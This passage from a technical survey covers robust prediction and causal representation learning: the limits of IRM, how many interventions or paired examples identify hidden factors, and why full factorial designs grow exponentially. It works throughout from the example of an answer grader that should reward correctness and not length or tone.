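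| ColoredMNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

These figures are weak support for the theory because "diversity" here is a proxy. For CelebA and Waterbirds, low diversity means that the environments share a strong spurious correlation, and high diversity means that the researchers reduced this shared bias to zero. Any training method should do better without the bias, and ordinary training, which doesn't use environments, improved the most. IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds.

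The ColoredMNIST comparison is closer to the theory, since Zhou and colleagues varied how much the link between colour and label differed between training environments. But their high setting was a difference of 0.8, which means that colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in one environment and at most 20% in another. Colour is then a poor guide to the label in the pooled data, which probably explains why ordinary training gained 22 points. IRM also beat ordinary training by seven points at zero diversity, where comparing environments should reveal nothing about colour, so at least part of its advantage must come from something else.

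### Computational barriers

Even when the data identify the core features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. Any efficient algorithm for these problems, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve a problem they assume to be hard, which is to find a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label. Related conjectures about finding hidden clusters in random networks motivate this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from them.

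Two environments are enough to build such a problem, so the barrier does not depend on a shortage of environments. However, the difficulty comes from finding the predictive combination. Only one feature's relation to the label changes between environments. That feature is separate and visible, so an algorithm can easily detect it, and deleting it would leave the problem just as hard.

Gu and colleagues prove a result that concerns invariance more directly and relies on a more standard assumption. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables gives the same nonzero linear predictor in two environments, even when the exact covariances of all the variables in both are known. With 20 variables there are about a million sets to check, and with 100 about 10³⁰. NP-hard means that an efficient algorithm for this problem would also provide one for every problem whose solutions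 are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture called P ≠ NP.

More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact. The problem stays hard in essentially the same sense even when the invariant predictor is identifiable. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error on all such problems. But this is a worst-case result, and many practical problems may be easier.

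Gu and colleagues therefore propose a method that is efficient under extra conditions on how the variables are related. The more that including a variable makes the best predictions vary between environments, the more the method penalises the weight on that variable. With no penalty, the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As the penalty grows, the solution moves gradually towards the invariant predictor, if the extra conditions hold.

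A developer may prefer to enforce invariance only partially, because strict invariance can discard useful information. In Gu and colleagues' version of the cow and camel example, the background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs from one environment and 70% from another. Ignoring the background is the safest choice if the link might reverse, but it can reduce accuracy wherever the background still matches the animal more than half the time.

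## How many interventions are needed to identify hidden factors

IRM and related methods compare environments to find a robust predictor. Causal representation learning is more ambitious and compares them to recover the hidden factors behind the data. Let Z be the list of hidden factors, such as an answer's correctness, length and tone, and let X be what we observe, such as the answer's text. Then X = g(Z), where g is an unknown mixing function. The goal is to recover Z from X up to two harmless ambiguities, the order of the factors and the scale of each one.

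The factors may influence one another. Hedges take up words, for example, so a more confident tone may make answers shorter. In the unpaired setting, each environment supplies a separate collection of examples, and nothing links an answer in one collection to an answer in another, as a counterfactual pair would. The mixing function is the same everywhere, and the collections differ because of interventions on the factors. An intervention on length could take several forms:

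- A soft intervention changes how length depends on its causes. A teacher might encourage confident students to explain more, which would weaken the effect of tone.
- A perfect intervention removes the dependence but still lets length vary. Each student might draw a word count from a hat.
- A do-intervention fixes length at one value, such as 200 words for everyone.

### Two models that fit the same data

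Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a two-factor example in which one factor never receives an intervention. To make it concrete, call Z₁ length and Z₂ tone, both measured as deviations from their averages. In one model, which we can call the linked model, tone affects length:

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁ and Z₂ = ε₂,

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

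The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. An intervention on tone creates a second environment by cutting the variance of ε₂ to 1/4. The covariance matrix of X₁ and X₂ is [[20, −16], [−16, 13]] in the original environment and [[8, −7], [−7, 25/4]] after the intervention.

Now take an independent model, in which tone has no effect on length:

Z₁ = ε₁ and Z₂ = ε₂,

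X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂.

This model gives the same two covariance matrices. Substituting the noise terms into either model gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. The variance of X₁, for example, is 4 + 16 = 20 before the intervention and 4 + 16/4 = 8 after it. Since the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, the covariances fully determine the distribution of the data, so no number of further examples from these two environments would distinguish the two models.

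Tone equals X₁ + X₂ in both models, but length differs. Length in the independent model equals the sum of length and tone in the linked model.

This disagreement would affect anyone making counterfactual pairs. To raise tone by 1 and hold length fixed, a designer has to change (X₁, X₂) by (2, −1) under the linked model but by (4, −3) under the independent one. If the linked model is true, the change of (4, −3) also lowers length by 1, so a designer who trusted the independent model would shorten answers while making them more confident, and believe that only the tone had changed.

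An intervention on length would distinguish the linked model from the independent one. Suppose students draw their lengths at random, with variance 1, and tone varies as it did originally. The linked model then gives the covariance matrix [[8, −6], [−6, 5]]. The independent model can't produce this matrix by changing its own Z₁, because the term 4Z₂ alone gives X₁ a variance of 16, more than the 8 in the matrix.

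The intervention has to break the link between tone and length. If it only changed the variance of ε₁, both models would still fit, since they express X₁ and X₂ through the same noise terms. Data from a single environment can never show that hidden factors influence one another in this setting, because an analyst can always treat the independent noise terms as the factors.

### One perfect intervention per factor

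Squires and colleagues prove that the original environment plus one perfect intervention on each hidden factor is enough to identify the factors, the causal links between them and the mixing function. They assume that the factors influence one another linearly and that the mixing is linear. The solution is unique up to relabelling the factors, once a convention sets their scales. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance how many factors there are or which one each intervention changed.

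The proof uses the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Each factor contributes one term to it, and that term comes from the formula that computes the factor's noise from X. In the linked model, ε₁ = 1.5X₁ + 2X₂ and ε₂ = X₁ + X₂. The original precision matrix is therefore

(1.5, 2)(1.5, 2)ᵀ + (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ = [[3.25, 4], [4, 5]].

An intervention on one factor replaces that factor's term and leaves the others alone. The precision matrix changes by one new term minus one old term, so the change has rank 1 or 2, where the rank counts the independent directions in a matrix. The two-factor example shows how an analyst can use this to recover the factors:

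1. The intervention on tone changes the precision matrix by [[3, 3], [3, 3]]. This has rank 1 and is a multiple of (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ, so tone is proportional to X₁ + X₂. The rank is 1 because tone has no causes among the factors, and the intervention can therefore only rescale its term.
2. The intervention on length changes the matrix by [[−2, −2.5], [−2.5, −3]], which has rank 2. Length must therefore have a cause among the factors.
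3. After the intervention on length, the precision matrix is [[1.25, 1.5], [1.5, 2]]. Subtracting tone's term, [[1, 1], [1, 1]], leaves (0.5, 1)(0.5, 1)ᵀ, so length is proportional to 0.5X₁ + X₂.
4. Subtracting tone's term from the original matrix leaves (1.5, 2)(1.5, 2)ᵀ. Since 1.5X₁ + 2X₂ is length plus tone, the noise in length is length plus tone, which gives back the equation Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁.

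With more factors, the algorithm starts with those that have no causes, removes the directions it has found, and repeats the process on factors further down the causal chain. Soft interventions provide less information. One per factor is enough to recover which factors influence which, directly or through others, as long as each intervention changes more than the amount of noise, but it generally isn't enough to tell which influences are direct.

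Squires and colleagues also prove that d interventions are necessary in the worst case. With fewer, the factors remain ambiguous for some models and some choices of target. Other choices of target may reveal more. If the only intervention in the example were on length, the rank of 2 would show that tone affects length, but their preliminary calculations suggest that the coefficients would remain ambiguous. If the factors were visible and only the causal links were unknown, the worst-case minimum would be d − 1, one fewer than when the factors are hidden.

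This requirement depends on allowing every factor to affect every observed variable. Some earlier methods that Squires and colleagues review need no interventions, because they assume that each hidden factor has at least two observed variables affected by no other factor. In the school, a word count and a page count might be two such variables for length. Those methods also need linear relations and non-Gaussian noise.

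The theorem assumes unlimited data, so Squires and colleagues tested an adapted algorithm on finite samples. At each sample size, they simulated 500 random models with five factors and ten observed variables. The errors fell as the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They then fitted a model to gene activity in 90,000 lung-cancer cells and checked whether the algorithm could recover that model from simulated data. The effects in the fitted model were weaker, so they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples. An experiment that satisfies the theorem's conditions may therefore still be too small to recover the factors.

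### Nonlinear mixing

Text and photographs are unlikely to be linear functions of their hidden factors. If g, the function that maps factors to data, can be nonlinear, the analyst needs stronger interventions, more interventions or further assumptions to identify the factors.

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that g is a polynomial and use do-interventions. They train an encoder to turn X into estimated factors and a polynomial decoder to turn the estimates back into X. Perfect reconstruction alone forces each estimate to be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. To see why, suppose there is one factor z, and both the true mixing g and the decoder have degree 2. The decoder uses the estimate and its square, and under the theorem's conditions each must be a polynomial in z of degree at most 2. If the estimate contained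 z², its square would contain z⁴, which exceeds that limit.

The do-intervention then isolates a factor. Ahuja and colleagues require one of the estimates to stay constant across the data where one factor, such as length, is fixed. If that estimate put any weight on tone, it would change whenever tone changed. It must therefore depend only on length, which it recovers up to a shift and a change of scale. The argument requires the other factors to vary in every direction while length is fixed, but it requires no assumption about how the factors influence one another.

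A do-intervention has an advantage in the linked model because making everyone write answers of the same length keeps 0.5X₁ + X₂ constant, which reveals length directly. When g is smooth and invertible but not a polynomial, one do-intervention per factor is no longer enough. In that case, Ahuja and colleagues recover a factor approximately from many collections that each fix it at a different value.

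*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) makes weaker assumptions about g. The mixing function g can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse, and the factors can influence one another in almost any way. For more than two factors, the theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each.

Suppose two such environments both break the link between tone and length. Length is normally distributed with variance 1 in each, but its mean is 0 in one and 1 in the other. For any text, the probability density in the environment with mean 1, divided by the density in the environment with mean 0, is exp(length − ½). The other factors and the mixing function contribute equally to both densities, so their contributions cancel. The logarithm of the ratio therefore recovers length up to a shift, even though g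 is unknown.

A comparison with the original environment is harder to interpret because tone still affects length there, so the ratio depends on both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues nevertheless prove that, when there are only two factors, the original environment and one perfect intervention on each factor are enough to identify them, provided the distributions avoid a particular coincidence. Without that condition, a wrong model that mixes up which factor each intervention changed might still fit the data.

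For larger numbers of factors, the analyst must know which two environments share each target, but not what that target is. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, note that this is a substantial assumption. When each intervention changes one factor, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, except for the factors' names. However, two interventions per factor may be more than necessary. In a simulation with three factors and a known causal order, von Kügelgen and colleagues approximately recovered the factors from one intervention on each.

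According to the comparison by Ng and colleagues, work by Varici and colleagues allows nonlinear causal relations and soft interventions on single factors but assumes the mixing is linear. Its method recovers all the causal links if the relations are nonlinear, though an estimated factor may still be mixed with some of its causes.

| Result | Causal relations | Mixing | Interventions | What the data identify |
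| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per factor | Factors up to order and scale, and causal links |
| Varici and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear | Soft, on single factors | Factors possibly mixed with some of their causes, and causal links |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention on each factor of interest | Those factors up to order, shift and scale |
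| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | Almost any | Smooth and invertible | One perfect intervention per factor, barring a coincidence | Factors up to order and a nonlinear change of scale, and causal links |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, more factors | Almost any | Smooth and invertible | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Factors up to order and a nonlinear change of scale, and causal links |

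### Intervening on several factors at once

All of these results use interventions that change one factor at a time. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) reduce the number of environments needed by changing several factors in each. They prove that a number proportional to log d can be enough when the causal relations and the mixing are both linear.

Each intervention produces an environment that holds a chosen set of factors constant. For any two factors, some environment has to fix the first and leave the second free, and another has to do the reverse. Suppose there are 20 factors and six environments. There are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, so we can assign a different trio to each factor and fix the factor in those three. Any two trios each include an environment that the other lacks, so the condition holds. Each environment fixes ten factors, and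 six interventions are enough, whereas fixing one factor at a time would take 20.

Under linear mixing, changing one factor moves X along one direction, and fixing that factor removes the direction from the data. To find the direction for tone, the analyst looks for directions of variation shared by all the environments in which tone is free. Every other factor is fixed in at least one of these environments, so tone's direction is the only one they all share. The analyst doesn't need to know which factors each environment fixed, because they can work this out from the number of directions that different environments share.

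Every factor must still be a target somewhere, because the condition on pairs requires each factor to be fixed in some environment that leaves another factor free. If length were never fixed, its direction would appear in every environment where tone is free, and the analyst could not tell tone's direction from a mixture of the two. The same ambiguity arose in the two-factor example, where the models disagreed about whether a change of tone moves X by (2, −1) or (4, −3). These vectors differ by (2, −2), which lies along length's direction, (−2, 2).

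Using this smaller number of environments adds other requirements. Each intervention has to hold its targets completely constant, and X can't contain measurement noise. To recover the causal links, the analyst also needs data without interventions under two noise settings, and the ratio of the two noise variances has to be different for every factor. The error in the estimated mixing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. But for causal effects of a given strength, the number of examples needed for the guarantee on the causal links grows roughly with d².

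Lee and colleagues note that the logarithmic count can't be improved in general. Even if the factors were visible and the targets known, the number of interventions would have to grow at least in proportion to log d.

### Environments without controlled interventions

Schools or hospitals rarely differ because someone changed a carefully chosen set of factors. Ng and colleagues allow what they call general environments, in which the changes can be soft, can affect several factors at once and can have unknown targets. They also allow nonlinear mixing. In exchange, they assume a particular form for the causal relations, such as a nonlinear function of a factor's causes plus Gaussian noise, and they need many environments. The minimum they give for n factors is

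3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1.

Here S is the number of factors that influence no other factor, E is the number of pairs of factors that remain dependent when all the others are held fixed, and T is the number of groups of three factors in which every pair remains dependent in this way. In a chain of three factors, where the first influences the second and the second influences the third, E = 2, T = 0 and S = 1, so the minimum is 14 environments. For a chain of 20 factors, the minimum is 116, compared with 40 under the paired scheme of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

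General environments can therefore replace single-factor interventions, but they don't always recover each factor separately. The estimate of a factor may include one of its direct causes if that cause also directly influences everything the factor influences, so the estimate of a factor that influences nothing may include all of its direct causes. If tone affects length and length affects nothing else, the estimate of length may contain tone, as it did in the independent model. In a simulated chain of three factors, Ng and colleagues recovered the first two cleanly, but their estimate of the third also depended on the second.

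Ng and colleagues don't require interventions to target factors individually, but they still require each factor's mechanism to change. They assume that the environments vary enough for certain derivatives of the factors' log-density to change independently. If a factor's mechanism is the same in every environment, the joint log-density of that factor and all the factors that directly or indirectly influence it always has the same second derivative with respect to that factor. The assumption then fails, however many environments there are.

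### What a robust predictor needs

A developer who only wants a robust predictor may not need to identify every factor. If a grader should ignore both length and tone, the ambiguity between the linked and independent models is harmless. The directions in which the two factors move X span the same plane in both models, and methods such as ISR-Mean need only that plane.

The ambiguity would matter if Z₁ were correctness instead of length, because the independent model's version of correctness would be correctness plus tone, and a grader that relied on it would reward confidence. A robust predictor requires a clean separation between core and spurious factors, but the spurious factors can stay mixed with one another.

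The theorem by Ahuja and colleagues suggests a way to isolate only the core factor, correctness, without intervening on length or tone. If correctness varies on a continuous scale, a developer could collect answers that are all equally correct but differ freely in every other respect. Under the theorem's assumptions, these answers and the original data together identify correctness up to a shift and a change of scale. The developer could then use a few labelled answers to set the pass mark.

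The developer might not need an intervention, since the theorem also applies to examples selected from existing data to share one value of a factor. But this wouldn't work with the school's original answers, because selecting correct ones also fixes length and tone.

### Predicting the effects of actions

A developer may also learn less than expected from identifying the factors. If the data determine a factor only up to an arbitrary change of scale, as in the results of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the data can't determine the exact outcome of setting that factor to a particular value. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a measure of how strongly one factor influences another is the same in every model consistent with their data.

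Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model predicts the effects of interventions on its variables, but someone has to decide which real-world action counts as which intervention. This problem would remain even if the scale were known.

In one example, L and H are a person's low-density and high-density cholesterol, scaled so that both have mean 0 and variance 1. A heart-disease score equals 2L − H plus noise, so L raises the score and H lowers it. An analyst who sees only total cholesterol, L + H, finds that the average score rises by ½ for each unit of the total. A causal model fitted to these data therefore predicts that raising the average total by 1 will raise the average score by ½. But raising the total by 1 through L raises the average score by 2, while raising it by 1 through H lowers the average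 score by 1.

A defender of the model could reply that neither action was a genuine intervention on total cholesterol, because each also changed the balance between L and H. But if an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction, no experiment can prove the model wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under this circular rule, every causal model that fits the original data makes correct predictions about interventions.

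Avoiding the circular rule means giving up something that looks reasonable. They consider four requirements:

- If an action produces the same distribution as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the analyst is considering.
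- An action that creates dependencies the model rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

For any action that changes the data, these requirements together imply the circular rule. One way to avoid this circularity is to drop the first requirement and accept only perfect interventions. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a perfect intervention, raising L counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the result refutes the model. Another way is to accept only the simplest action that achieves the intended change. In one of their examples, whether a model passes then depends on how the analyst measures simplicity.

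The identifiability theorems assume that each environment comes from an intervention of a stated kind, so they take an answer to this question for granted. Length in the school example could be like total cholesterol. A student can lengthen an answer by adding padding or by showing more of the working, and a model learned from one kind of change may give wrong predictions about the other. Jørgensen and colleagues raise the same concern about language models. Developers might try to make a model more honest through human feedback or another training procedure, and there is no established convention for whether these count as the same intervention on honesty.

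## What paired examples reveal about hidden factors

A counterfactual pair shows the same answer under two conditions, whereas the methods in the previous section compare separate collections of answers. Ahuja and colleagues note that before-and-after observations of a single case carry much more information than the distributions alone. In the linked model of length and tone, an analyst had to compare three covariance matrices to work out how length affects the data. One exact pair that differs only in length shows this directly, because its difference vector lies along (−2, 2).

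Training on pairs often recovers factors as a group without separating them. Suppose a network takes an answer as input and outputs two numbers. If the numbers are 2 × correctness and −tone, the network has recovered each factor individually, up to scale. If they are correctness + tone and correctness − tone, each number mixes the two factors, but both factors can be computed from the two numbers together. In this second case, the network has recovered the factors as a block, meaning that the learned block equals h(true block) for some invertible function h of the whole block. Individual recovery requires a separate invertible function for each factor.

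### The content and style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse a common way to train image networks without labels. A developer alters each photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a network called an encoder to give both versions similar outputs. In their model, the hidden factors divide into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they can change:

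x = f(content, style) and x′ = f(content, new style).

Each alteration changes a random subset of the style factors. The factors can depend on one another, and content can influence style, but style can't influence content. The encoder g minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. An encoder that gave every photograph the same output would make the first term zero, and the entropy term rules this out. With unlimited data, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum recovers the content as a block, under four conditions:

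- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an input determines all its factors.
- The factors are continuous, and essentially every combination of values can occur.
- Every style factor changes in some pairs, and factors that change together can move freely near their original values, not only in lockstep.
- The encoder outputs as many numbers as there are content factors.

The outputs exclude style because if one depended on a style factor, some pairs would differ enough in that factor to change the output, and the first term would no longer be zero. The entropy term keeps content in the outputs. If there were two content factors and both outputs recorded the same one, the outputs would lie on a line instead of filling a square, so their entropy would be lower. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the same result without the entropy term for encoders that are invertible by design.

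### The grader with length pairs only

To apply the theorem to the grader, suppose that correctness, length and tone vary continuously and are strongly but not perfectly correlated. The designer makes pairs that differ only in length, so length is the style, and correctness and tone are the content. The encoder's two outputs then contain everything about correctness and tone and nothing else about the answer. One output might be the sum of correctness and tone, and the other their difference.

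The encoder therefore preserves tone as fully as correctness. Content is defined without reference to the grade, so it includes any spurious factor that stays the same within each pair. The constraint on a linear predictor's weights allowed the predictor to use tone but didn't encourage it, whereas the entropy term here rewards the encoder for keeping tone. A grader trained on the encoder's outputs can use correctness, tone or both, depending on the labels and on whatever else favors one option.

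If the designer adds pairs that change tone, correctness is the only content left, and a single output recovers it up to a change of scale. This works only if the changes to length and tone are independent enough. If every shortened answer also becomes more hesitant by the same amount, the difference between length and tone never changes, so it counts as content too.

The encoder's number of outputs also matters. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, encoders with too few outputs learned a mixture of the content factors, and those with too many used the spare capacity to store some style. If a designer overlooks tone and gives the encoder a single output to represent correctness, that output would probably blend correctness with tone.

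Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of alterations implicitly determines what counts as content, and they urge particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

### Tests on simulated data and rendered images

Their first experiment used five content factors and five style factors. After training the encoder, they tried to predict the true factors from its outputs and measured R², the share of variation that the predictions explained. R² for content was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. For style, it was 0.07 when all factors were independent, but 0.80 when content influenced style. Some of that increase is expected, because even if an encoder stores only content, its outputs still carry information about the style factors that content influences. Being able to predict length from a network's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the network stores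 length separately.

The second experiment used computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under a coloured spotlight and against a coloured background. The researchers made some pairs by changing chosen factors and rendering the scene again, and others in the usual way, by altering the finished image. The table gives R² for several factors. For object class, it gives the accuracy of a linear classifier choosing among the seven options, where guessing would score about 0.14.

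| What the pairs varied | Object class | Spotlight position | Background hue | Spotlight hue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hues, redrawn | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positions, redrawn | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Rotations, redrawn | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Positions and hues, redrawn | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
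| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

As the theorem predicts, the encoder kept the background hue almost perfectly when the pairs changed only positions or rotations, and dropped it when they changed the hues. If the task were to recognise the object, the background hue would be spurious, but an encoder trained on pairs that varied only position would still have kept it.

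According to the theorem, the encoder should have kept spotlight hue when only positions or rotations changed, but the R² for hue was 0.00. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so a real encoder can lose content, perhaps because some factors are hard to see in the image.

The result for small crops is the most worrying for a developer. Cropping left both the object's class and the background hue unchanged, so both should have been content, and under the theorem the encoder should have kept both. It kept the hue and lost the class entirely. Adding colour distortion raised the class score from 0.14 to 1.00. An unvaried spurious factor can therefore displace a core factor in practice. Similarly, networks trained on the collages of four pictures learned only the easiest picture.

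Altering a finished image also tends to change several factors at once, often in correlated ways, which can violate the third condition. For example, rotating the picture changed the object's position as well as its rotation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw a similar trend, with some caveats, in real photographs of objects moved by a robotic arm.

### Pairs with unknown changes

A developer may have pairs of examples, such as nearby frames of a video, without knowing what changed within each pair. These pairs can still be used to separate the individual factors if every factor changes in some of them.

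*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the factors are independent. In each pair, k randomly chosen factors take new values and the others stay the same. The analyst knows k but not which factors changed. The main condition is that every factor has some chance of being the only one left unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. For the grader with k = 1, a pair that changes only length leaves correctness and tone unchanged, and a pair that changes only tone leaves correctness and length unchanged. Comparing the two pairs isolates correctness, the only factor unchanged in both. If all three kinds of pair occur, the data identify every factor up to order and a change of scale.

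When there are many factors, this condition requires many of them to change in each pair. Two pairs that each change k of d factors share at least d − 2k unchanged factors, so isolating one factor requires k to be at least (d − 1)/2. With 20 factors, at least ten must change in every pair. Yet in the experiments the method worked better when fewer factors changed. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and comparing more than two pairs at a time would presumably isolate a factor with fewer changes per pair.

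If no pair changes tone, any two pairs that both leave correctness or length unchanged also both leave tone unchanged, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose neatness never changes either, and that tone and neatness are independent Gaussian factors with equal variance. Then (tone + neatness)/√2 and (tone − neatness)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with that variance, and no pair changes them. Nothing in the data distinguishes these two combinations from the real factors, so at best tone and neatness can be recovered as a block.

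Locatello and colleagues' practical method compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. For each pair of images, it treats the numbers that differ least between the two lists as representing the unchanged factors, and replaces each of them in both lists with the average of its two values. Across five image datasets, this separated the factors better than training on single images.

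An older method needs to know which factor changed. In tests on images of a robotic arm, this knowledge generally helped when only one factor had changed, but the method performed worse when others had changed too. A designer who thinks an edit changes only length, when it also changes tone, would run into the same problem.

### When the factors influence one another

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the factors are independent. Each pair shows a system before and after a perfect intervention on one randomly chosen factor. The noise in all the other factors stays the same, but the intervention also affects any factors that the chosen one influences. In the linked model, where tone influences length, an intervention on tone therefore changes both tone and length.

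The analyst doesn't know which factor the intervention targeted in each pair. But each factor must be the only target in some pairs, however few, and some pairs must show no change. If the factors are real-valued and the mixing is smooth and invertible, unlimited data of this kind identify every factor up to order and a change of scale, along with the causal links. The comparable theorem without pairs generally used two interventions per factor.

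The proof first sorts the pairs by target. With three factors, describing both members of a pair generally takes six numbers. If the intervention targets a single factor, four are enough: the three original values and the target's new value. The pairs for each target therefore lie on their own four-dimensional surface, and with unlimited data the surfaces can be told apart. The proof then uses the fact that a perfect intervention draws the target's new value independently of the original values. A learned factor that mixed the target with other factors would still carry information about the original values, so it would not fit the data.

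Even with perfect pairs, the guarantee fails if the interventions never target one of the factors. When tone rises by one unit, the data move by (4, −3) in both the linked model and the independent one, so pairs that change only tone can't show whether the estimate of length contains tone.

Brehmer and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network that learns the noise term behind each factor. They used noise terms because an intervention changes only the target's, even when its effects spread to other factors. They compared this network with one that used the same pairs but assumed the factors were independent. A score of 1 means that each learned number represents a single factor.

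| Data | Allows causal links | Assumes independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two simulated factors | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Rendered objects, three factors | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Robot arm and lights | 0.97 | 0.34 |

On the first two datasets, both networks identified the intervention's target correctly at least 96% of the time. Identifying the targeted factor was therefore not enough to separate that factor from the ones it influenced.

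The method worked reliably with up to about ten factors and got worse with more. It also struggled when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so it would presumably struggle with a factor like correctness if answers were simply right or wrong. Brehmer and colleagues describe the setting as far from practical, partly because two moments in a real video are unlikely to share all their noise. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of before-and-after scenes, notes that earlier work often assumes the noise is shared. It includes pairs from photorealistic simulations and real-world observations.

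| Result | Relations among the factors | What has to change | What the pairs identify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Dependence allowed, but style can't influence content | Every style factor, in some pairs | The unchanged factors, as a block |
| Locatello and colleagues | Independent | A known number of factors per pair, in sets that isolate each factor | Each factor |
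| Brehmer and colleagues | Any causal links without loops | Each factor on its own, in some pairs | Each factor and the causal links |

### Several views of the same case

A brain scan and a blood test from the same patient can form a pair, just as an original and an edited copy can. They form a pair because both reflect some of the same factors, such as inflammation, though each also reflects factors that the other does not. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) report in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* that earlier work on such data mostly recovers the shared factors as a block.

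Their first theorem shows that the factors shared by a group of views can be recovered as a block. Suppose each student gives a typed answer, which reveals correctness, length and tone, an oral answer, which reveals correctness, tone and accent, and a diagram, which reveals correctness and neatness. The typed and oral answers share correctness and tone, so these are recovered together. The typed answer and the diagram share only correctness, which isolates it. As with edited pairs, a spurious factor is separated from the core one only if it is missing from one of the views. The theorem also requires that factors specific to one view don't influence the shared ones. When the typed answer is compared with the diagram, tone is specific to the typed answer, so the requirement would fail if tone affected correctness.

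A second theorem from Benhamza and colleagues recovers every factor individually, including those that appear in only one view. It needs no interventions or labels, but it assumes more about how the views overlap. For each view, there must be another that shares no factors with it, and no third view may share factors with both. The typed answer, oral answer and diagram would fail this condition because all three reveal correctness. The theorem also requires the causal links to be sparse in a particular sense.

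Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe block recovery as weaker than individual recovery but often more realistic. They also found, on the CausalVerse benchmark, that the effect of a causal constraint depended strongly on the training task used with it, such as reconstructing an image or predicting a hidden part of one. A theorem about the constraint alone may therefore be a poor guide to which method works best.

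### Predicting new conditions without full recovery

A developer who only wants to know how the data would look under a new condition may not need to recover the factors. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse when two models that agree on all observed conditions must also agree on an unseen one. They compare conditions using the logarithm of a density ratio, the same quantity used in the previous section to recover length from two unpaired environments.

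Suppose the school offers a reward of strength a for long answers, and this multiplies the density of each combination of hidden factors by exp(a × length), followed by rescaling so that the total probability is 1. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of answers at strengths 0 and 1. Doubling the reward doubles the log-ratio, so the distribution at strength 2 is

p₂(x) ∝ p₁(x)² / p₀(x).

The school could predict p₂ from the first two collections without recovering length, tone or correctness. It could not predict the effect of rewarding confidence from them, because neither collection contains a change in the incentive for tone. Two models could match p₀ and p₁ exactly and still predict different effects for that reward.

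## How the number of combinations grows with the number of factors

Making both length pairs and tone pairs varies each of the grader's spurious factors, but the training data may still lack some combinations of them. An experiment that includes every combination is a full factorial design. With k binary factors, it has 2ᵏ combinations, or cells. That is 8 cells for the grader's three factors, 1,024 for ten factors and 1,048,576 for twenty.

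Changing one factor at a time reaches very few of these cells. Suppose one factor is core and the other k − 1 are spurious. The designer starts with the school's two kinds of answer, all ones and all zeros, and changes one spurious factor at a time in each. This adds 2(k − 1) cells to the original two, making 2k. With ten factors that is 20 cells out of 1,024, and with twenty it is 40 out of more than a million.

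### A majority vote that fits every pair

For the three-factor grader, changing one factor at a time labels six of the eight cells. The two missing ones are the correct answer that is short and hesitant, (1, 0, 0), and the wrong answer that is long and confident, (0, 1, 1). A rule can grade each of these either way, so four rules fit:

- pass if the answer is correct (the intended rule);
- pass if it has at least two of the three properties;
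- pass if it is correct, or if it is both long and confident;
- pass if it is correct and also long or confident.

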